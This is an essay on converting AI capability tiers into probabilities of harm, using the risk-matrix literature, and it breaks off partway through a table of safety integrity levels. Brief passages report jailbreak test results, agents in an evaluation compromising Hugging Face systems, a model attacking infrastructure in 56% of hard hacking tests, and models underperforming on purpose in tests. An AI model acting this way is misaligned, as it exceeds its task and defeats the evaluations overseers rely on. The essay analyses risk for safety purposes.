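# Converting AI capability tiers into probabilities of harm

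## What a capability tier says and what a probability of harm needs

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions they will take if it does. Many of them rate their models by capability tier, an ordered rating of what a model can do, such as "High" or "Critical". A model moves into a higher tier when it reaches a capability threshold. A probability of harm is the chance, between 0 and 1, that some specified damage happens. Converting tiers into probabilities means working out how likely that damage is once a model has reached a given tier.

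On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest tier on its scale and one it had given to no earlier model. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later and repeated the rating at the top of its *Safety overview* (2026).

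Nobody can work out from the rating how likely a catastrophic cyberattack is. The percentages in *Path to Astra* are all test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. It also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

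Those refusal rates mean that the share of requests that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% on Sol to 8.5% on Astra, but the danger may not have fallen as much. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, and each succeeds independently at those rates. The probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.59¹⁰, or 99.5%, on Sol and 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%, on Astra, which is less than a twofold reduction. These figures don't describe an actual attack, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has classifiers and monitoring behind the refusals. Converting a test score into a probability of harm requires further facts about who attacks, how often, and what stands in their way.

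### How the frameworks word their tiers

Astra's rating comes from the scale in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two named tiers in each of three categories. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
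| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

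OpenAI generally reserves High for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for those that bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it puts no numbers on "significantly" or "meaningful". OpenAI comes closest to stating a frequency in its entry for High biological and chemical capability, where it describes the associated risk as a significantly increased likelihood and frequency of terror events with known agents. A reader still can't tell whether that means one extra event a decade or one a century.

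This is partly by design. OpenAI uses capability evaluations to set the tier, and separately assesses how likely severe harm is in deployment once safeguards are in place. The tier describes the model before safeguards are added, and is meant to trigger them.

The wording of the tiers still makes them hard to convert into probabilities. Each cyber tier requires only one of two different abilities. A model that produces zero-day exploits in bulk but can't plan a campaign is Critical, and so is a model that plans campaigns but finds few new flaws. There is no reason to expect the same chance of harm from both. The scale also stops at Critical, so a successor far stronger than Astra would get the same label. OpenAI doesn't state how Critical in one category compares with Critical in another. For biology it has in mind biological agents that could kill millions, and for self-improvement, research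 that moves too fast for oversight.

Anthropic's policy used to rest on a single scale of numbered AI Safety Levels. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, instead sets thresholds in four areas and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each. The areas are sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, the automation of research and development, non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. A model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons when it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons when a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds) to build a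 weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. For non-novel weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", which again describes a change in probability without giving its size.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind defines several of the misuse levels in terms of additional expected harm at severe scale. Expected harm is in principle a number, probability multiplied by damage, but DeepMind's definitions don't give a value for it.

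Tier definitions also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to track the threat better, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI rated Astra under wording from April 2025, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) committed the company to evolving the framework. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers share capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Anyone who attaches a probability to a tier therefore has to say which version of the tier they mean.

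### Order without distance

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of measurement scales in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race, where the runner in second place may be just behind the winner or a full lap behind. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so four kilograms is twice two kilograms. Probability has a true zero and a maximum of 1, and people use it as a ratio scale, on which a 2% chance is twice a 1% chance.

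Capability tiers are ordinal, which means they only rank models. Scoring a model 1 if it is below High, 2 if it is High and 3 if it is Critical gives the same ranking as scoring it 1, 10 or 500. Any conclusion that changes with the scores therefore comes from the choice of numbers rather than from information in the tiers.

If tiers are converted to numbers and averaged, the ranking of the same two models can depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose that one model is High in both cybersecurity and biology, and another is Critical in cybersecurity and below High in biology. If below High, High and Critical are numbered 1, 2 and 3, both models average 2. With 1, 10 and 500, the models average 10 and 250.5, and the second looks far worse. With 1, 10 and 11, they average 10 and 6, and the second looks safer.

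For the same reason, a tier doesn't determine a probability of harm. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances of some harm in a year from models at the three tiers. If harm never becomes less likely as capability rises, other things being equal, the order of the tiers implies only that p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃. The values 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.02% satisfy this, but so do 1%, 30% and 90%, which make the probability for Critical 4,500 times as high. Outside evidence about one tier narrows the range for the others a little. If someone establishes that the probability for High is 1%, the probability for Critical could still be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

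Other things may not be equal between tiers. Developers put stronger protections on models in higher tiers and may also train them to behave better. After agents in an OpenAI evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to do so in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. If that behaviour held outside the test, the more capable model could be less dangerous on this particular route to harm.

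A finer measure of capability would not by itself give a probability of harm. For example, perplexity, the quantity in OpenAI's November proposal, measures how well a language model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Differences and ratios between perplexity values are meaningful. But a drop from 20 to 10 is twice as large as a drop from 10 to 5 in raw perplexity, and the same size on a logarithmic scale, which researchers use just as readily. Only evidence about harm can show which of these scales, if either, tracks the chance of harm.

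### What a probability statement has to specify

Suppose someone claims a 1% chance that Astra causes a disaster. Nobody can check or dispute this yet, because too much is missing.

A probability of harm needs a defined event, including how severe the harm must be. OpenAI's definition of severe harm could set the threshold, and the choice matters because attacks that cost a million dollars are far more common than attacks that cost hundreds of billions. The definition must also specify what counts as the model causing harm. OpenAI considers two pathways for cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own, which can happen inside the company before any release. A probability of misuse alone leaves out the second pathway.

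A probability of harm also needs a stated period, because people who leave it out can disagree tenfold without noticing. A 1% chance per year, if it stays constant and the years are independent, comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten years, whereas a 1% chance per decade is about 0.1% per year.

The probability of harm also depends on who has access to the model. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, and later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The exploit-development results it published reflect Daybreak Blue access, so they describe what a vetted defender gets, not the default product. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it outside the developer's controls. Anthropic considers both such theft and use of the product in its recommendations on chemical and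 biological weapons.

The statement also has to name the safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a good reason not to assign a single probability to "Critical", but it still allows a probability for a stated set of safeguards. If anything, Amodei's argument depends on such probabilities, since claiming that a safeguard lowers the risk means comparing the probability of harm with and without it.

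Last, the figure can be the total risk or the uplift. Baseline risk is the probability of the same harm without the model, and uplift is the increase caused by access to the model. If the chance of a severe cyberattack in a year is 2% without a model and 3% with it, the total risk is 3% and the uplift is one percentage point. The same uplift sounds much worse when described as a 50% increase over the baseline, which is also correct.

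The choice of baseline can determine how much risk a model appears to add. For High biological capability, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also allows for "marginal risk analysis", which argues that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The same model can offer large uplift over the tools of 2021 and hardly any over its rivals, so the absolute risk from all such models can be high even when each developer truthfully reports a small marginal risk. Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk in that situation, which is right because marginal and absolute risk can't substitute for each other.

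With the gaps filled, the claim might be that there is a 1% chance that, between 3 September 2026 and 2 September 2027, misuse of Astra leads to at least one cyberattack that does $200 billion or more of damage and would not have succeeded without Astra, given the access rules and safeguards that OpenAI had at release. The 1% figure is invented, but the claim is specific enough for people to argue about.

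### Estimates, calibrated probabilities and bounds

Even a complete statement doesn't specify what kind of number the 1% is. It could be a best estimate, the figure an assessor finds most reasonable given the evidence. Assessors can produce a best estimate for almost anything, which makes it useful but is also a weakness.

A probability is calibrated if it comes from a set of forecasts whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of a thousand events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 1%, for example, about ten occur. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so it can't be established from a single forecast of one catastrophe, however carefully the forecaster reasoned.

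A conservative bound is a value that analysts argue the true probability does not exceed. It is useful for deciding whether a risk is low enough, but not for comparing risks. Suppose one hazard has a bound of 5% and a true probability of 0.1%, because data are scarce, and another has a bound of 3% and a true probability of 2%. Ranking them by their bounds would put the less likely hazard first. Bounds can also apply to the wrong quantity. OpenAI suggests using a conservative upper bound on the evaluation results for models that underperform on purpose in tests. This is a bound on capability, and turning it into a bound on harm requires a link between the two.

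When a risk estimate is given in words, it can be unclear which kind of number the writer means. Anthropic says its periodic Risk Reports quantify risk, but the section headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, state conclusions in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Without agreed numerical ranges, such phrases form another ordinal scale, and the relabelling argument applies to them as it does to tiers.

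Uncertainty about the true rate of harm is different from chance variation in outcomes. Suppose assessors give each of two hazards a 10% probability of causing harm next year. They know that the first has an annual rate of 10%, but think the second is equally likely to have a rate of 0% or 20%. After five years without harm, their forecast for the first hazard should still be 10%. For the second, the probability that the rate is 20% should have fallen from 50% to 0.8⁵ / (1 + 0.8⁵), or about 25%, which lowers the forecast for the following year to about 5%. Research can reduce uncertainty about a rate, but not the chance variation that remains when the rate is known, so a single figure without a spread around it doesn't show how much there is left to learn.

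The tier itself can be uncertain. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it took more than three weeks to settle on the rating. Anthropic said in February that ruling out one of its research-automation thresholds had become increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. A conversion should therefore average the chance of harm over the possible tiers, weighting each by its probability. In a made-up example, an assessor gives a model a 70% chance of being Critical and a 30% chance of being High, and puts the chance of harm at 2% if it is Critical and 0.5% if it is High. The overall chance of harm is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or 1.55%.

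### Why anyone wants the conversion

Tiers are enough for triggering precautions, and a developer might prefer not to convert them into probabilities because the conversion can go wrong in so many ways. But tiers don't help a developer compare risks. A company with money for one more safeguard can't tell from the labels whether a Critical cyber model or a High biology model needs it more.

Tiers also cannot show when safeguards suffice. OpenAI released Astra on the judgment that its protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but outsiders have no figure to check that judgment against. A risk threshold, which is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm, would provide one, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks providers to set criteria for the risks they accept. Industrial engineers have long used safety integrity levels, each of which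 stands for a range of failure probabilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as something to build towards, and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

Putting numbers on the probability of harm exposes disagreement, and this benefit depends least on the numbers being right. Two reviewers can both approve a model as "Critical, with sufficient safeguards" while one assumes a one in ten thousand chance of harm per year and the other assumes one in twenty. Once they write the figures down, they can see that they differ by a factor of 500 and look for the estimate they disagree on, which may be the number of capable attackers, the odds of getting past the safeguards, or the damage a successful attack would do.

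## Avoiding the known errors of risk matrices

Engineers and risk managers ranked hazards on ordinal scales long before anyone rated AI models. They usually use a risk matrix, a grid that rates a risk by combining a likelihood category with a severity category. Critics have documented in detail how risk matrices mislead people, and most of their findings also apply to capability tiers.

To build a matrix, an assessor divides likelihood and severity into bands. Three to eight bands per axis is typical, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, and the bands can be words or numbers. Each combination of a likelihood band and a severity band forms a cell. The assessor colours the cell green if risks there are acceptable, yellow if someone should monitor and, where possible, reduce them, and red if they require action. A team then lists what could go wrong, estimates the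 likelihood and severity of each item, finds its cell, and starts with the items in red cells.

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) critiques an example from oil drilling with six bands on each axis. The example covers three possible outcomes when a well starts losing drilling fluid. Many companies number the bands from 1 upwards and multiply each outcome's two band numbers to get a score. The table compares this score with the expected loss (probability multiplied by loss).

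| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | $2.5 million |

The expected losses use typical values from Thomas and colleagues of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million. The scores rank the three outcomes in the opposite order to their expected losses. The colours don't correct this, since severe loss of fluid is red and the other two are yellow. A company that follows this matrix works first on the outcome with the smallest expected loss. The $50 million for a blowout is an assumption that probably understates the matrix's error, because BP's Macondo blowout cost about $50 billion and would fall in the same top band as a loss of $21 million.

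### Wide cells and reversed rankings

A risk matrix gives all the risks in a cell the same rating, however much they differ. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this range compression. For example, a cell that covers probabilities from 1% to 10% and losses from $1 million to $100 million includes both a 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 9.9% chance of losing $99 million. The first has an expected loss of about $12,000 and the second about $9.8 million, roughly 810 times as much. Expected losses within a cell can differ by up to the ratio of its highest to lowest probability times the ratio of its highest to lowest loss, here 10 × 100, or a factor of 1,000.

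Wide cells also produce reversed rankings at their edges. Suppose the next likelihood band starts at 10%. A 9% chance of losing $90 million stays in the cell just described, with an expected loss of $8.1 million. An 11% chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $0.22 million, but it falls in the cell above and gets a higher rating than the first risk, whose expected loss is about 37 times as large. The reversal is even worse for a company that fears one ruinous loss more than many small ones, because the risk with the lower rating is the one that could be ruinous.

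*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a risk matrix from a US military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but the one-ounce spill counts as negligible in severity, so the first fault rates medium and the second rates high. Yet the first fault spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

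Krisper also compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On his scales the car scores 6 and the plane 4, even though the plane leaks almost eight times as much oil (200 litres a year against 26). Krisper says it leaks twice as much, because he mistakenly puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year.

Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The hazards in the other pairs share a rating or sit in cells whose ranges of risk overlap. People reduce the resolution further by avoiding the ends of a scale. Thomas and colleagues checked the six oil-industry papers that had enough data and found that 83% of likelihood scores fell in the middle categories.

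Redrawing the bands can also change how the outcomes rank. Thomas and colleagues made each band in the drilling matrix n times as wide as the one before, and varied n between 2 and a little over 3. They tried this on each axis, with ascending and then descending numbering. In three of the four arrangements, the order of the three outcomes depended on n. There is no established rule for choosing n, so a team could get the ranking it wanted without changing its estimates.

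### What a consistent matrix would look like

Cox asked what a matrix would have to look like to avoid the worst of these errors, and proposed three conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them for non-mathematicians:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a line that slopes upwards from a green cell to a red one passes through a cell of some other colour on the way, so that a small increase in likelihood and severity can't take a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top.
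- Consistent colouring: cells that contain equal risks have the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox demands it only for red and green.

If likelihood and severity are each scaled from 0 to 1 and risk is their product, all points with the same risk r lie on the curve likelihood = r / severity, which falls as severity rises. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so these curves cut across them. When a red cell and a green cell share an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge enters both cells. Part of the green cell lies above the curve and part of the red cell lies below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. Weak consistency therefore rules out any red cell that shares an edge with a green cell.

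A similar argument keeps red out of the bottom row and the leftmost column. Cells there reach down to zero likelihood or zero severity, so each contains risks as small as anything in the green corner. Adding the other two conditions, Cox proved that the whole bottom row and left column must be green and that the next row and column can't contain red. For a matrix with three colours and equal bands, this leaves one possible colouring at three by three and one at four by four. The four-by-four version looks like this:

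| Likelihood | Severity 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 50–75% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 25–50% | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–25% | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In this matrix, a 24% chance of the worst possible outcome is green. The colouring is logically sound, because the product of 0.24 and 1 is smaller than any risk in a red cell. But the matrix can't be used to assess catastrophic risks, because they would all fall in the bottom row and be rated acceptable. Equal-width likelihood bands are therefore unsuitable for rare disasters. Practitioners also seldom meet Cox's conditions. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that recommend matrices to petroleum engineers, and all 30 broke at least one condition.

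### Worse than a coin toss

Cox's most alarming result concerns hazards whose likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. His example uses a two-by-two matrix and assumes that frequency = z − severity, where z is a constant. The matrix rates hazards low if they are low on both scales, high if they are high on both, and medium otherwise.

Suppose each hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, and the matrix splits both scales at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so it rates medium, and its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.4, so it rates low, but its risk is 0.14, more than double. Every medium hazard has a risk of 0.125 or less and every low hazard has a risk above 0.125, so the matrix ranks every medium hazard above low hazards that are riskier.

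If severities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75, two thirds of the hazards rate medium and one third low. Two hazards picked at random have different ratings with probability 4/9, and the matrix always puts them in the wrong order. The other 5/9 of pairs have the same rating, so the assessor has to guess and is right half the time. The assessor therefore gets the order right in 5/18 of cases, or 28%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

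The result depends on how frequency and severity are correlated in the hazards being rated. If frequency equalled severity instead, with severities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same matrix would correctly order every pair of hazards with different ratings, and the assessor would be right 75% of the time.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect frequency and severity to be negatively correlated in many if not most uses of risk matrices, because risk managers work hardest to make the worst outcomes rare. They tested the effect of this correlation on twelve infections spread by blood transfusion, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The matrix ranked the infections in the right order by category despite a strong negative correlation of −0.81. Range compression was as bad as the theory suggests, since risks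 rated "low" differed by as much as a factor of a thousand.

Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after they fitted a curve to the data and invented four more hazards consistent with it. The matrix rated two of the invented hazards medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus low even though its observed risk was 3. They concluded that the problem is real but limited in practice. That seems fair for blood transfusions, though it rests on twelve infections whose severities they assigned by judgment. The matrix also did well partly because no real infection fell in the middle range, where reversals can occur.

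AI models are likely to follow the negative pattern, because developers put their strongest protections on their most capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High for cybersecurity, let through 41% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, and GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical, let through 8.5%. On a two-by-two matrix, Sol would score low on capability and high on leakage, Astra would score the reverse, and both would rate medium. If the two models received the same requests, Astra would do more damage only if each request that got through did more than 4.8 times as much harm as one that got through on Sol. A decision-maker needs to know that multiple, but the matrix doesn't show it.

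### Multiplying ranks

The drilling scores treat band numbers as quantities, so the ranking can depend on which way the bands are numbered. Most of the 30 petroleum papers number them upwards, so that 6 is worst, but five number them downwards, so that 1 is worst. With downward numbering, the drilling outcomes score 2 × 3 = 6 for severe loss of fluid, 4 × 2 = 8 for loss of well control and 5 × 1 = 5 for a blowout. Low scores are now the urgent ones, so the blowout moves from last place to first, even though the information about the well is the same.

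Manufacturers do the same with three scales in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure for listing the ways a product or process could fail and deciding which to fix. Engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe, how likely, and how hard to detect it is. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, and work first on the failures with the highest numbers.

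Reliability engineers object that the scores are ordinal, so multiplying them has no meaning. The products are also unevenly spaced. According to an article in Quality Digest, only 120 of the values between 1 and 1,000 can occur. The largest are 1,000, 900, 810, 800 and 729, with gaps of 100, 90, 10 and 71, so the size of a gap doesn't show how much the risk differs.

Different failures can also get the same risk priority number; 120, for example, can arise in 24 ways. One is a failure with severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, which might kill someone but which inspectors nearly always catch. Another is a failure with severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, a nuisance that inspectors never catch. The number doesn't help a manager with money for only one fix choose between them. It also distorts the value of improvements. Cutting the occurrence score from 2 to 1 halves the number,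 while cutting it from 10 to 9 reduces it by a tenth. If each point on the occurrence scale stands for a ten-fold change in frequency, both fixes make the failure ten times rarer.

Krisper also objects to counting a hazard as less severe because someone can detect it, but this objection is weaker. If inspectors catch 90% of faulty brakes before they leave the factory, the risk to drivers is ten times lower, so multiplying severity by the chance of occurring and the chance of escaping detection would be correct. FMEA's formula is reasonable, but FMEA applies it to ordinal ratings, which are the wrong kind of number. Since 2019, the car industry's own handbook has offered an alternative called action priority, which gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection.

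Designers of AI risk scores could easily repeat this error. A score that multiplies 1-to-10 ratings for capability, attacker interest and weakness of safeguards would have the same gaps and ties. A score of 120 could describe either a model that can help design a pandemic but has good safeguards, or a weak model with no safeguards.

### The same mistakes with capability tiers

Averaging a model's tiers across domains to get a single figure can make a riskier model look safer. The choice of numbers for the tiers can reverse the ranking, as it did in the relabelling argument, but averaging can mislead even when the numbering is agreed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the tiers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and that the yearly chance of severe harm in a domain is 0.001% for a model below High, 0.1% for a High model and 5% for a Critical one. A model that is High in three domains averages 2,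 and its chance of causing severe harm in at least one of them is about 0.3% if the domains are independent. A model that is Critical in one domain and below High in the other two averages only 1.67, but its chance is about 5%, roughly 17 times as high.

Counting tiers instead doesn't help, because safety frameworks don't define how many High ratings make a Critical one. The international standard on risk assessment, as Vatanpour and colleagues quote it, likewise warns that matrix ratings can't be aggregated, because the scale doesn't define how many low risks make a medium one.

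Another error is treating each step up the scale as a fixed multiple of danger, such as ten times, because steps aren't equal even in matrices whose bands have numbers. In the drilling matrix, moving from the lowest likelihood band to the next multiplies the midpoint by six, from 0.5% to 3%, while moving from the third to the fourth only doubles it, from 7.5% to 15%.

Thomas and colleagues measure the distortion with a "lie factor", the proportional rise in the real quantity divided by the proportional rise in the score. Between the third and fourth loss bands, the midpoint rises 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, while the score rises 33%, from 3 to 4. The lie factor is therefore 11.4. In one paper they reviewed, the likelihood axis had an average lie factor of 5,935.

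No one can calculate a lie factor for capability tiers, because the tiers have no midpoints. The outer tiers are also open-ended, since "below High" covers everything from a spell checker to a model that narrowly missed the threshold. Suppose High did correspond to a yearly chance of harm between 0.1% and 1%, and Critical started at 1%. A developer that reacts only to changes of tier would respond if the risk rose by about a fifth, from 0.9% to 1.1%, but not if it rose about eightfold within High, from 0.11% to 0.9%.

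"High" in cybersecurity also does not necessarily mean the same amount of risk as "High" in biology. Definitions vary even within one industry. "Frequent" means more than once a year in one of the petroleum papers and more than once in ten years in another. Publishing a definition does not ensure that readers follow it. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which the guidelines defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but participants interpreted it as anything from 43% to 99%.

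The meaning of a label varies even more between domains, because the harms start from different baselines. Suppose a model doubles the chance of some severe cyberattack from 10% to 20% a year, and that of some severe biological attack from 0.01% to 0.02%. Both could count as significant increases and be labeled High, but the first is 10 percentage points and the second is 0.01, a difference of a factor of 1,000. The severities may differ just as much in the other direction, if the cyberattack costs money and the biological attack kills a million people.

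FMEA has a version of this problem within its severity scale. Krisper notes that the scale runs from annoyances through failures of secondary and primary functions to failures of safety, as if these differed only in degree. The Ministry of Defence's guidance allows one matrix to cover different kinds of loss if assessors can express them all in common terms, such as money. For AI harms, that means putting a price on deaths, which developers may be reluctant to do in public. The alternative is to keep a separate probability for each harm and never add the labels together.

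### Bands with numbers on them

Some people who recognize the flaws of risk matrices still defend them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists many limitations but values matrices for showing complex data concisely and producing timely results in a workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep them, as long as they inform decisions rather than drive them. Even Thomas and colleagues concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than nothing, because anything that gets people discussing risks is helpful.

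Risk matrices take little effort, but that is a weak reason to use them. The drilling team had already estimated a 40% chance of losing $1–5 million before it placed anything in a cell. Multiplying those figures takes seconds, whereas placing the risk in a cell discarded them. A team without figures still has to guess a risk's size to place it in a cell, and the guess goes unrecorded. A safety article from Wolters Kluwer makes the related complaint that people spend hours arguing over whether to score a risk 3 or 4, when they would do better to map accident scenarios and check the critical controls.

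There is also little evidence that risk matrices improve decisions, and Thomas and colleagues know of no published study showing that they do. Quantitative methods face a similar difficulty, which makes the lack of studies weaker evidence against matrices. Krisper says of both approaches that years may pass before a risk materialises, and by then the people who assessed it have often left.

In the best version of the defence, the bands have numerical limits and are logarithmic, so each covers the same ratio. Suppose the likelihood bands are 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100%, numbered 1 to 4, and the loss bands are $1–10 million, $10–100 million, $100 million–$1 billion and $1–10 billion, also numbered 1 to 4. One step on either axis is then a factor of ten, so it makes sense to add the band numbers, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

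A total of 5 always means an expected loss between $100,000 and $10 million, whether it comes from a rare loss of billions (1 + 4) or a likely loss of a few million (4 + 1). Multiplying the band numbers would give the rare loss of billions a score of 4 and a risk in the second likelihood band and third loss band a score of 6, although the two cells cover the same range of expected losses. Multiplication therefore underrates rare catastrophes relative to risks in the middle of the grid, which is a flaw in a tool for assessing AI.

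Logarithmic bands also avoid the worst consequence of Cox's theorem. The bottom row no longer reaches zero, so a rare catastrophe doesn't have to be green. If totals up to 5 are green, 6 and 7 yellow, and 8 red, the matrix satisfies both weak consistency and betweenness, but only if every band has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. A top band of "over $1 billion" or a bottom band of "under 0.1%" would bring the problem back.

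Risks of very different sizes can still tie. The 9% chance of losing $90 million now scores 3 + 2 and the 11% chance of losing $2 million scores 4 + 1, so two risks that were ranked in the wrong order are now tied, even though the first has 37 times the expected loss of the second. Two risks with the same total can differ in expected loss by a factor of 100, and two whose totals differ by one can still be in the wrong order. The order is guaranteed to be right only when the totals differ by two or more. The scores are therefore good enough for sorting risks into ones to study now and ones to leave for later, but not for choosing between two with similar totals.

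Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise of this kind for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it as semi-quantitative, with coarse bands spanning orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities. Assessors combine a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with a likelihood level with stated odds, and read the result off a ten-level matrix. They estimate the likelihood by multiplying three terms: the probability that the capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists, and the probability of harm if it is misused.

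If an assessor puts the first term between 10% and 100% and each of the other two between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 0.001% and 1%. Each band spans a factor of 10, but the product spans a factor of 1,000. It reaches either extreme only if all three terms are at the same end of their bands. If the assessor treats the terms as independent and considers every value within a band equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of the range spans a factor of about 46. That is still wide, but far narrower than the 500-fold disagreement possible between two reviewers who assign the same tier. Coarse bands also suit the evidence, since an expert who can defend "between 1% and 10%" may have no grounds for saying 4%.

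The approach works only if the assessor carries the limits of the bands through the calculation and looks up the matrix level at the end. If the assessor records only "level 6", the level is another ordinal label and everything Cox found applies to it.

The formula covers only misuse, so harm from a model acting on its own needs a separate estimate. A capability tier informs only the first term, which OpenAI in effect sets close to 1 when it rates a model Critical. The rating does not measure how many people will try to misuse the model or how often they will succeed, and in this example those two terms contribute a factor of 100 to the uncertainty.

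## Learning from industrial tiers that are defined by probabilities

Unlike AI capability tiers, the safety integrity levels (SILs) that engineers use for emergency shutdowns and railway signals are defined by probabilities. The levels come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic safety systems in almost every industry except aviation and medicine.

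A SIL applies to a safety function, which is one specific protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The higher the level, the less often the function may fail. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, reproduces the bands for all four levels:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
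|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (up to 1 in 10) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (up to 1 in 100) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
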